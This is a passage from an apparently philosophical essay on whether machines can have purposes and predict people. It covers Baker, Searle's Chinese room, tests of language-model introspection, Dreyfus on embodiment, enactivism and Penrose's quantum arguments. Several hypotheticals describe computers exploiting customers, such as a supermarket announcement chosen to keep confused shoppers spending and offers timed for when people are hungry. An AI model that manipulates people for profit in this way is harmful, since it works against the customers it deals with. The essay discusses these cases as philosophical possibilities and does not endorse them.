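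Baker's own later work, which Berkich quotes, gives a better example. A dog that has buried a bone wants it, remembers where it is and digs there. The dog has a point of view but no concept of itself, and Baker came to count this as a minimal kind of agency. Berkich thinks the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity came close to it. Mission control told them where to go, but they mapped the obstacles and worked out their own routes. He describes this as intention "of the crudest sort", and admits it would take a further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and wants.

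In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that no action has to involve a first-person thought. Suppose François ducks under a table because somebody is about to shoot him. We can explain this by saying that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François will be safe under the table. Most philosophers would add that he believes "I am François". Cappelen and Dever think the explanation can be complete without that belief.

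Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, use a robot called Robbie to try to make it more plausible that an agent can act without a first-person perspective. Robbie has a map of the world on which its own body is one object among many, labelled R. To put a book on a table, its program finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance between them and moves the book. Its designers also give it target maps, and it changes the world to match them. Nothing on the map indicates which object Robbie is, but Robbie seems to act. They say Robbie need not represent this fact to act, just as a baseball player doesn't need beliefs about the mathematics of a ball's flight to catch it.

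Several philosophers have defended the first person against Cappelen and Dever. Stephan Torre imagines that David's trousers catch fire and Susan sees it. Both believe that David's trousers are on fire, but David drops to the ground and rolls, while Susan runs for a fire extinguisher. Cappelen and Dever can say that they act differently because only David is able to make David roll. To rule this out, Torre supposes that Susan can also make him roll, by a magical power she doesn't know she has. She still wouldn't use it, and Torre thinks only David's first-person belief explains the difference. Cappelen and Dever reply that people's beliefs don't always determine which abilities they use. A runner may finish an ultramarathon even though she is sure she can't. They suggest that habit explains some of these differences.

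José Luis Bermúdez asks why someone would collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to them that they might have won. Cappelen and Dever answer that explanations of actions assume normal conditions. For example, Alex picks up a glass because she is thirsty and believes there is water in it. She wouldn't pick it up if she believed that this would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but that doesn't mean her action depends on a belief about torture.

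Bermúdez's example seems stronger to me than this reply, because it is normal to hold a raffle ticket without having checked its number. Some actions do require us to find out that we are the person somebody has described, but it doesn't follow that every action does.

R differs from the other labels on the map because the program uses Robbie's motors to change R's position. If that link is enough for a simple first-person perspective, a machine can have one; otherwise, Robbie seems to act without one. Either result is a difficulty for Baker. She could insist that a real agent needs a fuller understanding of itself, but then her argument would show only that machines lack the kind of agency that people have. Ball argues in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* that if the mind works by computation, nobody has indexical thoughts, in which case people would be no better off than machines.

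### The Chinese room

Baker asks whether a machine can think about itself. John Searle asked the broader question of whether running a program could make a machine think about anything. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) discusses work by Roger Schank's group at Yale on programs that answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. If we ask whether he ate it, the right answer is no, although the story doesn't say so.

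Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside send in stories and questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match the characters by shape and sends characters back, which the people outside find as good as a native speaker's answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

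In Searle's view, the Chinese room lacks original intentionality, which means being about something without depending on an observer's or designer's interpretation. Tomas's shopping list is about salmon only because people read it that way, whereas his memory that his daughter hates mussels is about her without anyone interpreting it. Searle thought the symbols in a computer were like the shopping list. Dennett denied that even people have original intentionality in this strong sense.

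Many critics gave what Searle called the systems reply. They said that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rule book and boxes does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that this doesn't follow. Something can be true of a part of Searle without being true of Searle, just as his immune system can recognise a virus that he can't. His brain might be running a second mind that understands Chinese without his knowing. This sounds strange, but so does Searle's thought experiment. A language model with 70 billion parameters does roughly 140 billion calculations for each piece of a word it produces. At one calculation a second, Searle would need more than 4,000 years for each piece, so our intuitions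 about what he would understand are probably unreliable.

According to the robot reply, the computer needs a camera and arms so that its symbol for a hamburger is connected to hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more characters into the room, and that some of the characters he sent out would move the arms without his knowing it. He added that the reply gives up the claim that a program alone is enough for understanding. He was right about that, but his first point again concerns what the man in the room knows, while the reply was about the robot.

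Searle regarded the brain as a machine, so he accepted that machines can think. But he held that running a program is not enough to make something think, and that it would also need causal powers like the brain's.

### Intentions in language models

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue that systems such as ChatGPT understand, believe, want and intend. They start from the premise that chatbots perform actions such as answering questions and making suggestions. They then argue that answering a question normally requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and action requires intention. They leave aside whether the systems are conscious. Searle would reject the premise, since he would say a chatbot answers questions only in the sense that the Chinese room does.

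Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argued in *Science* the same year that large models are better understood as a cultural technology than as agents. Like libraries and print, they pass on what people have already worked out. On this view, a chatbot's sentence is about salmon in the same way as a sentence in a library book. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald had raised a problem for this kind of view in 2024. A language model can invent a name and keep using it for the same thing. No person has used the name before, so its reference can't come from earlier human uses, though one might answer that it comes from the reader.

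An intention is also a commitment, and researchers can test for commitments. In 2025 Jen-tse Huang and colleagues asked language models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then asked many times, for each number, whether it was the right one. If a model had settled on a single number each time, its rates of answering "yes" to the ten numbers should have added up to about 1. For most of the models, the total was far from 1, which suggests that they hadn't chosen a number. But a language model can commit over a shorter stretch, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku settled on the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that led to it. A model that can write private notes could also record its number in them.

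In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for something like a first-person perspective in a language model. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually replied that the word was a mistake. When he also inserted the internal activity for "bread" at an earlier point, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. This suggests its reply depended on a record of its earlier states, not only on the text. In another test, Lindsey inserted a concept, and the best model noticed and named it in only about 20% of trials.

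Other researchers found less evidence that models can observe themselves. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Mahowald reasoned in 2025 that if a model can do this, its reports should match its own behaviour better than that of a very similar model. They tested 21 models on questions about grammar and found no sign of this. In 2026 Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's insertion test on models that anyone can download. These models could detect that something unusual had happened but couldn't reliably identify it, and tended to guess common things such as an apple.

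So some models can monitor their own states a little, though not reliably. Baker might compare this to the self-defrosting refrigerator. It is also hard to say what a chatbot's "I" would refer to. J. Johnson's mistake was about a person with one body and one life, but the same model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and a single conversation can move from one computer to another. David Chalmers suggested in 2025 that we are talking to something tied to the particular conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware.

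### What an outsider can predict

If Baker and Searle are both right, a machine can't have purposes of its own, but it might still be able to predict, imitate or exploit ours. Ruling that out would require a further premise, such as that only a being with a first-person perspective can work out how other such beings will behave.

Neither Searle nor Baker defends this premise. Searle even assumes in his thought experiment that imitation succeeds, since the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. When the room answers that the man didn't eat the hamburger, it also correctly answers a question about somebody's purposes. Baker wrote that a Turing test can at best show that we make mistakes, so she allows that a machine might pass one. She also concluded that machines can't lie, because lying requires an intention to deceive. But a computer can still display a false sentence, and a customer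 who believes it may lose as much money as if a person had lied.

Baker's view implies that the shop's computer doesn't choose to offer Tomas wine. We could say instead that its program displays the most profitable suggestion. This change in wording doesn't affect what Tomas sees on the screen, or premise 4.

Thomas Nagel's paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) might seem to provide the missing premise. Bats find their way by making high-pitched calls and listening to the echoes. Nagel argued that there is something it is like to perceive the world this way, and that we could not learn what it is like from any objective description, because such a description leaves out the bat's point of view. If he is right, there may be facts about Tomas's experience that a machine could never grasp.

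But an observer can predict behaviour without grasping such facts. In experiments reported in 1973, James Simmons trained bats to go to the nearer of two targets. He then replaced the targets with loudspeakers that played each bat's calls back to it after a delay, like an echo. By changing the delay, he made the missing targets seem nearer or further away, and the bats chose accordingly. He didn't need to know what this was like for them. Similarly, if the taste of salmon affects what Tomas orders, his orders are evidence of how he likes it, and if it affects nothing he does, an observer can predict his behaviour without knowing about it.

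A person's response to an experience is harder to predict when the experience is new to him, because there are no records of how he responds to it. But his own point of view may not help him predict it much either. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2009 that women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately from another woman's rating of the man than from his photograph and profile.

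Jane Heal probably came closest to defending the missing premise. She argued in the 1990s that to predict what someone will conclude about a subject, we have to think about the subject ourselves, because no theory could list in advance everything that might be relevant. People may well make predictions this way, but thinking about a subject doesn't require thinking about oneself. A chess program can predict a good player's move by looking for a good move, without having a first-person perspective.

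Baker suspected, in a footnote, that computers generally couldn't solve problems involving thoughts like the one Perry had in the supermarket. She gave no argument for this, and for prediction it seems to be wrong. Suppose a supermarket's computer has tried two announcements on hundreds of shoppers who were following their own trails of sugar. 80% of them kept walking after an announcement that asked the customer with the torn sack to stop, but only 20% did after one that asked all customers to look in their own carts. If a shopper who keeps walking spends an extra 50p on average, the first announcement earns the shop 40p per shopper and the second earns it 10p. A computer that maximised sales would play the first. It would exploit the difference between thinking "the shopper with the torn sack" and thinking "I" without being able to think either.

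## The objection from the body

Some critics think human purposes begin in the body, and the supermarket's computer has never been hungry or carried a heavy bag. To them, this matters more than whether it can think "I". One version of the objection is that people act on bodily needs and skills that nobody can write down as rules. Another is that things have meaning only for a living being, which can die. A third, mathematical version is that organisms are too complex for anyone to model in a way that a computer could use.

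### Which facts matter

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the early attempts to make computers think. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but three years later a ten-year-old novice beat the program that he and his colleagues had written. Dreyfus thought such research kept starting well and then getting stuck, partly because a computer had no way to tell which facts mattered.

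Dreyfus's example was betting on a horse race. We usually consider the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, and Dreyfus conceded that a machine restricted to these might do better than the average tipster. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. Either fact could decide the race, and the list of such facts has no end. A machine could never finish checking them all, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. Dreyfus said people keep these possibilities on the fringes of their consciousness until one becomes important, rather than going through the list.

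Which facts matter also depends on what a person cares about. The goldenrod matters to someone who has bet on the horse. The jockey's wife, who wants him home unhurt, may care more about the wet ground at the second fence, and someone there for a day out may care only about the rain.

Dreyfus argued that telling the machine what each person wants wouldn't solve this, because people often don't know what they want until they get it. A need may start as a vague feeling that something is wrong, and we find out what we needed when something relieves the feeling. The visitor may get restless after three races, try the bar, go for a walk by the river and only then realise that she wanted some quiet. Giving the machine a rule for picking out the relevant facts wouldn't help either, because it would need another rule to tell it when to use that one, and so on.

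In 1965 Dreyfus mentioned the body only in a footnote, as a view he would not defend there. Dreyfus (1972) gave the body a chapter in *What Computers Can't Do*. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that people can find what is relevant because their bodies cope with their surroundings without analysing them.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had described such skills in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and later summed up his view as "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

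The argument from bodily skills can be set out like this:

- To act sensibly in everyday life, people have to pick out the facts that matter from an unlimited number.
- They do this through needs and skills that nobody can fully state as facts and rules.
- A digital computer can use only stated facts and rules.
- So a digital computer can't act as sensibly as people do in everyday life.

If this is sound, it defeats premise 2, because much of what people do would then follow patterns that no computer could learn.

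### Learning without stated rules

The weak point is the claim that computers can use only stated facts and rules. It was a fair description of the programs Dreyfus was criticising, but a neural network can learn a skill from examples or practice without anyone describing the skill. The network does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not about horses or bicycles. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used trial and error to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle. They penalised the program when the bicycle fell over and didn't tell it how to steer.

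Dreyfus saw that networks avoided his original argument, but in 1988 he and his brother Stuart raised a different problem. Any set of examples can be extended to new cases in countless ways, and they thought a network would extend them as we do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours.

This is a better objection, but a machine may be able to borrow people's sense of what matters without sharing their needs. Betting on horses provides a good example. In 1994 the gambler William Benter described a computer system that he had used successfully for five years, betting on races in Hong Kong. It estimated each horse's chances from records such as past results, and then combined this estimate with the one implied by the public's bets:

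combined chance is proportional to (chance from records)^a × (chance from bets)^b

The numbers a and b, which Benter estimated from past races, set how much weight each source gets. Suppose only two horses are running, and one has a 60% chance of winning according to the records but 30% according to the bets. If a and b are both 0.5, its combined chance is about 45%. The people betting against the horse may have seen it sneezing, and the computer can benefit from what they saw without any information about goldenrod.

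When people describe a day at the races, they mention what mattered to them and leave out nearly everything else, so a language model that learns to predict their words also learns something about relevance. People blind from birth likewise learn a good deal about colours from what others say. The Dreyfus brothers' objection therefore applies mainly to needs and skills that leave few traces in anything the machine can learn from.

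### Something to lose

Enactivists, who include philosophers and cognitive scientists, start from what it is to be alive. Thompson (2011) traces the view to an early paper by the biologist Francisco Varela and describes living beings as "sense-making beings", which bring significance into the world by dealing with their surroundings. A standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Without organisms that can live on it, sugar would still be a chemical but not food.

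Froese (2017), in *Life is precious because it is precarious*, adds that this depends on the possibility of death. An organism has to keep recreating the conditions of its own existence, and if it stops, it dies. Its surroundings can therefore be good or bad for it. The argument's two premises are that things can matter only to a being that has to keep itself in existence in this way, and that present computers don't have to. If both are true, nothing matters to a present computer, so it can't have purposes of its own.

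A computer can also break or run out of power, but it doesn't have to do anything to hold its parts together, and it stays intact when someone switches it off. Some robots come closer to being alive. In 2010 Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues described EcoBot-III, which got rid of its own waste and got its energy from microbes that digested its food, but did not grow or repair its body. Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, doubt that either robots or deep neural networks have solved the problem of meaning.

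Even if the enactivists are right, their argument doesn't refute any of the four premises. In the 1880s the botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer lured bacteria into thin glass tubes by filling the tubes with substances that attracted them. He didn't need to live on what they lived on, and a mechanical pump could have filled the tubes just as well. Similarly, the shop's computer can pursue the objective its owners gave it even though they, not the computer, stand to lose if Tomas refuses the wine.

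Froese and Taguchi also point out a difficulty for their own side. If an organism's physics already determines everything it does, meaning seems unable to affect its behaviour. They suggest that nature is not fully deterministic, which would allow meaning to have an influence. But neither possibility gives much support to the view that machines can't predict people. As with the taste of salmon, meaning either makes no difference to what people do or affects their behaviour in ways a machine can learn if they are regular. An irregular influence would be as hard for Tomas's wife to predict as for a machine.

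### Too complex to model

The mathematical version is the only one that would rule out prediction directly. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, kept the core argument of their first edition, which had appeared in 2022. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, set it out in steps, which can be shortened to these:

- To build a machine as intelligent as a person, engineers would have to imitate the human brain and nervous system in software.
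- To do that, they would need a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave.
- The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
- So nobody can build a machine as intelligent as a person.

The conclusion is about general intelligence, which premise 2 doesn't mention. But Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that measuring complex systems gives "data to which no predictive model can be made to fit". If that were true of people, premise 2 would be false.

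They give two reasons. The first is that a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last one or two steps. That would have been a serious problem for Shannon's guessing machine, which looked back only two plays, but a language model can take account of thousands of earlier words. The second is that averages lose information about such systems. Imagine a bet that multiplies your money by 1.5 if a coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The average stake grows by 5% a round, so a huge number of people who each started with £100 would have about £13,000 on average after 100 rounds. But someone who got 50 heads and 50 tails would have 52p. The average is a poor guide to a typical player's result, yet the two multipliers and the coin are a complete model of the bet. So the fact that averages lose information about a system doesn't by itself make the system impossible to model.

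Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving one. Turing did prove an impossibility when he showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith instead argue from the limits of known methods and the opinions of eminent physicists. As quoted in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. That may be so, but calculus also had to be invented, so the need for new mathematics doesn't prove that the barriers are insurmountable.

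Rapaport also argues that a model can be useful without being complete. The water in a glass is a complex system, and engineers model it as accurately as the job requires. The shop needs even less accuracy. If it estimated Tomas's probability of accepting the wine at 0.23 instead of 0.30, it would still expect slightly more profit from the wine than from the cake.

Landgrebe and Smith object to partial models on the grounds that their errors grow exponentially. Errors in weather forecasts do grow this way, which is why a detailed forecast for a day three weeks away is nearly worthless. But forecasts for the next few days are good and have kept improving. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a network that learned from 39 years of weather data without being given the equations of physics. Its forecasts for up to ten days ahead were more accurate than those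 of the leading European system on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

Forecasters also keep taking new measurements. An error of 0.2 degrees that doubles every two days reaches 6.4 degrees after ten days, but a forecaster can start again from new measurements each morning. Similarly, an assistant that talks to Tomas gets a new measurement each time he replies. Exponentially growing errors are a good reason to doubt that a machine could predict what he will want in twenty years, but exploiting him for money doesn't require predicting that far ahead.

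Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about conversation now looks wrong. In a passage Rapaport quotes, they said that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared a few months after their first edition, and chatbots have since out-argued champion debaters. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that no chatbot responds appropriately in every conversation, but no person does either, and a machine can exploit people in the conversations it handles well.

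Their stronger point is that people and languages change, so past data may not represent the future. A company can deal with this by collecting new data, as long as it does so faster than people and languages change.

### What words leave out

We can also test how much a machine learns about bodily life from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of four language models from 2023. The ratings covered features such as how exciting a flower is, and how much we experience it by smelling or through movements of the torso. When asked about bodily experience, a model would reply that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

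People don't fully agree with one another about such questions, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model's ratings were less similar to a person's than another person's ratings were. The table shows how often they found no credible evidence that the model's ratings were less similar.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, concreteness and similar | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
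| The senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4's ratings agreed least with people's ratings for movement. The correlation with people's average ratings was 0.93 for how good or bad a thing is and 0.66 for how much they experience it through the hand and arm.

Two of the models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had learned from images as well as text. Xu and colleagues compared each of them with a text-only model from the same company. Generally, the more closely people rated a feature as related to sight, the more the models improved on it. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26% between the two Google models. The models' ratings of touch also got closer to people's, probably because we can see a lot of what we would feel, such as whether a surface is rough. The newer models may have differed from the older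 ones in other ways too, so the images may not explain all of the improvement.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done so badly on movement because people rarely describe their movements, or because understanding movement requires a body. If the problem is mostly that people don't write about their movements, other kinds of data could help. The ratings measure what a model has learned about words, which is only indirect evidence of how well it would predict what people do.

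### Learning from video and muscles

Video records a great deal that people never write down. In 2025 Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict a summary of what was missing. They then tested it on video from cameras worn by people cooking. One second before each action, such as opening a drawer, a system built on the network made five predictions of what the action would be. The right action was among the five about 40% of the time, averaged over the different kinds of action, compared with about 28% for the best earlier system.

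This is impressive given that there were thousands of possible actions, but opening a drawer is a small purpose. The system's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead, and the test didn't cover why anyone was cooking. After further training on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, the network could also plan how an arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. Dreyfus had accepted that someone might build an artificial agent with a body out of parts sufficiently like ours, but he doubted that a digital computer could run it.

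Sensors can pick up signals from inside the body too. Also in 2025, Patrick Kaifosh, Thomas Reardon and colleagues at Meta described a wristband that reads the electrical activity of the muscles that move the hand. They trained networks on recordings from thousands of people, and the networks worked on new people without adjustment. Wearers could write without a pen at about 21 words a minute, and training a network further on one person's handwriting made it more accurate.

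The wearers were trying to be understood, and it is easier for a machine to interpret deliberate signals than to work out what someone wants when he isn't trying to tell it. Still, muscle signals were similar enough from person to person that a machine without muscles could learn them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only something with a body can learn bodily patterns.

### Hunger, pain and restlessness

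A model that has learned only from text should be worst at capturing purposes that come from how a person's body feels at the time, especially purposes she never puts into words. She may leave a party because her shoes hurt but say that she has an early start. A dancer may change a step because it felt wrong, without being able to say why. The restless visitor at the races is another example, because nobody, including her, could have described what she wanted until she found it. The model should do better with purposes that people discuss at length, such as getting a promotion or winning an election.

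This is a bigger problem for emulation than for exploitation. A machine that had to stand in for Tomas all day would need to get hungry when he does and give up on a run when his knee starts to ache. A machine that only exploits his purposes can often use a rough sign of his bodily state, such as the time of day.

People are not very good at predicting these states either. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Those who would get it in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, chose unhealthy snacks more often than those who would get it just after lunch. When the day came, the researchers let everyone choose again, and many who had picked something healthy changed their minds. Anyone with a record of those choices could have predicted the change better than the office workers did.

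Suppose a takeaway company sends customers offers at different times and finds that 3% accept at six in the evening and 5% at ten at night. Its computer will send the offers at ten, without knowing what it is like to be hungry at that hour.

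## The objection from quantum physics

The takeaway company's computer works from a record of what its customers have done. Some critics think the physics of the brain means no such record could be enough. They tend to treat three separate claims as one: that the mind does something no computer can compute, that the brain uses quantum effects, and that quantum physics makes it impossible to copy a person or predict her exactly. Any of these could be true without the others. A computer chip depends on quantum effects, but everything it does is computable. Nobody can copy the exact quantum state of a pebble, but a pebble doesn't do anything a computer couldn't work out.

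The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defends the first two claims together. He argues from mathematics that human understanding is not computable, infers that physics must contain something noncomputable, and looks for it in quantum processes in the brain.

### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

Penrose starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them, and a computer that proves theorems works like one. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that for any consistent system with enough arithmetic, we can construct a statement that amounts to "This system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved that statement, it would have proved something false. So a system that proves only truths can't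 prove the statement, which means the statement is true.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that we can see that this statement is true although the machine can't prove it, so our minds are not machines. Adding the statement to the machine's assumptions doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new unprovable statement of its own. Penrose gave a more elaborate argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out roughly like this:

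1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, which means that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. So I know that Gödel's statement for F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that statement.
5. But if I am F, then F′ captures my reasoning, so F′ can prove it.
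6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

The usual reply is that nobody knows the second step to be true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians took 11 years to find the mistake in it. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if a mathematician is such a system, he can't prove that he is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers this step the weakest and tries to show that claiming to know one's own soundness by itself leads to a contradiction.

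Penrose answers that mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that he is concerned only with what they regard as "unassailably true". The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this answer too vague. It also doesn't remove the difficulty, since mathematicians would still have to know that nothing they regard as unassailably true will ever turn out to be false.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that a similar argument applies to people. Penrose can't affirm the sentence "Penrose will never affirm this statement" without contradicting himself, but anyone else can, and so can a computer program. Paul Benacerraf also objected, in 1967, that the system behind human reasoning might be so complicated that we could never write down Gödel's statement for it, and then we couldn't see that it was true.

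Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Penrose. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve, but his theorem doesn't determine which.

If Penrose is nevertheless right, a computer could never emulate a mathematician perfectly. Someone might object that a person makes only finitely many statements in a lifetime, so a program could contain them all, like Block's list of conversations. Lucas replied that the question is whether a computer can copy a living person, who could still do many different things. This is a good reply, because emulation has to cover new situations.

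Even if part of the mind is non-computable, a machine might still learn the regularities in what people do. Turing proved that no method can always tell correctly whether a program will eventually stop, but a tester who runs each program for a minute, and guesses that any still running will never stop, could be right much of the time. To defeat premise 2, the non-computable part of the mind would have to influence ordinary choices, such as whether Tomas buys wine, without leaving any pattern that a machine could approximate. Penrose's argument gives no reason to expect this, because it is about which mathematical statements people can know to be true.

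### Collapse in the brain's microtubules

In quantum physics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. When somebody measures its position, they find it in only one place. Physicists disagree about how this happens. Penrose thinks that gravity makes superpositions collapse without anyone measuring them. In Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves space and time, so a mass in two positions would curve them in two ways at once. Penrose thinks such a superposition is unstable, and calls its collapse objective reduction. He proposes that the outcome of this collapse is not computable.

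The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this could happen in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow tubes about 25 millionths of a millimetre wide that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. Microtubules are made of a protein called tubulin. According to Hameroff and Penrose's theory of orchestrated objective reduction, tubulins enter a shared superposition, and each collapse produces a moment of conscious experience and affects how neurons fire.

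The time before a collapse is given by

t = ħ / E

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy needed to separate the mass in one position from the same mass in the other. Using more tubulins increases E and makes the collapse come sooner. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that Hameroff and Penrose first chose 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves that repeat 40 times a second. This requires about 20 billion tubulins, as many as a few thousand neurons contain. Later versions of the theory allow collapses after a ten-millionth of a second, which requires about 10^15 tubulins.

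The shorter time makes it easier for the superposition to survive, but it is far too short to match the pace of thought. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that fast vibrations with slightly different frequencies could combine to produce slow ones. For example, two vibrations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second produce 40 beats a second, just as two slightly mistuned piano strings produce a slow throb.

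### How long a superposition could last

A superposition is hard to preserve in a warm, wet brain. If a water molecule bounces off a particle that is in two places at once, the molecule's path afterwards depends on where the particle was. Through this process, which physicists call decoherence, the surroundings come to carry information about the particle's position, and for practical purposes the particle behaves as if it were in one place or the other.

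Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly quantum superpositions in the brain are destroyed. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. For the neuron to be both firing and not firing, each of these ions would have to be both inside and outside, and a collision with any of them would destroy the superposition. He calculated that this superposition would last between 10^-20 and 10^-19 seconds, and that one in a microtubule would last 10^-13 seconds. The neural events that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

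Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002) that Tegmark had tested the wrong model. He had assumed that an electrical disturbance was in two places at least 24 millionths of a millimetre apart, the width of a microtubule. In their theory, each atomic nucleus is in two positions only about its own width apart, roughly a ten-millionth of Tegmark's distance. In Tegmark's formula, the time such a state lasts is inversely proportional to the separation, so this change alone lengthens it from 10^-13 to about 10^-6 seconds. They also treated the electrical charges on tubulin differently, which lengthened it further.

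| Superposition | Estimate by | How long it lasts, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| A microtubule | Tegmark | 10^-13 |
| A microtubule | Hagan and colleagues | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| A microtubule protected by ordered water and a gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |

Only the last estimate is long enough for the original version of the theory. It depends on the cell using energy to keep the water around its microtubules ordered. Hagan and colleagues compare this to how a laser works at room temperature. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber disagree with parts of both calculations but still conclude that Hameroff and Penrose's theory is incompatible with decoherence.

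Both sides accept that a neuron being in a superposition of firing and not firing is implausible. Tegmark adds that any quantum process in the brain would decohere as soon as it interacted with the neurons. But this doesn't rule out a quantum process that has finished by then, just as a quantum computer has finished its computation by the time somebody reads the answer and the superposition is lost.

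Some quantum theories of mind don't need long-lived superpositions. In a reply that shares Tegmark's title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Henry Stapp argues that decoherence plays a useful part in his own theory.

### Microtubules and anaesthesia

If consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disturbing them. Researchers have looked for this in isolated microtubules. When their protein, tubulin, absorbs ultraviolet light, the energy passes between some of its building blocks. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which the energy normally spread 6.6 millionths of a millimetre, but only 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that large networks of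 microtubules can emit ultraviolet light collectively, which is a quantum effect. Neither result shows that these effects matter in a living brain.

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested whether a drug that stabilises microtubules makes rats harder to anaesthetise, as it should if isoflurane works partly through microtubules. Eight rats breathed isoflurane in repeated sessions, and the researchers timed how long each took to lose the ability to turn over within 30 seconds of being placed on its back. Each rat received the drug after three to six sessions and then had eight to eleven more. The researchers timing the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug.

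After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness (plausible range 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight rats took longer. The effect is large, but every rat had the drug condition second, so the rats may have got used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could account for at most 40 seconds. Their other estimates of tolerance over short intervals suggested that rats might lose consciousness sooner with repetition.

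Their own data give more reason for doubt. When they left out eight unusual measurements, the plausible range for the difference fell to 13 to 43 seconds, and tolerance of 40 seconds would cover nearly all of that. Four other rats, which never received the drug, also took 69 seconds longer by the end of about 70 days of sessions. A second group on the same schedule, given only dummy injections, would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance much better.

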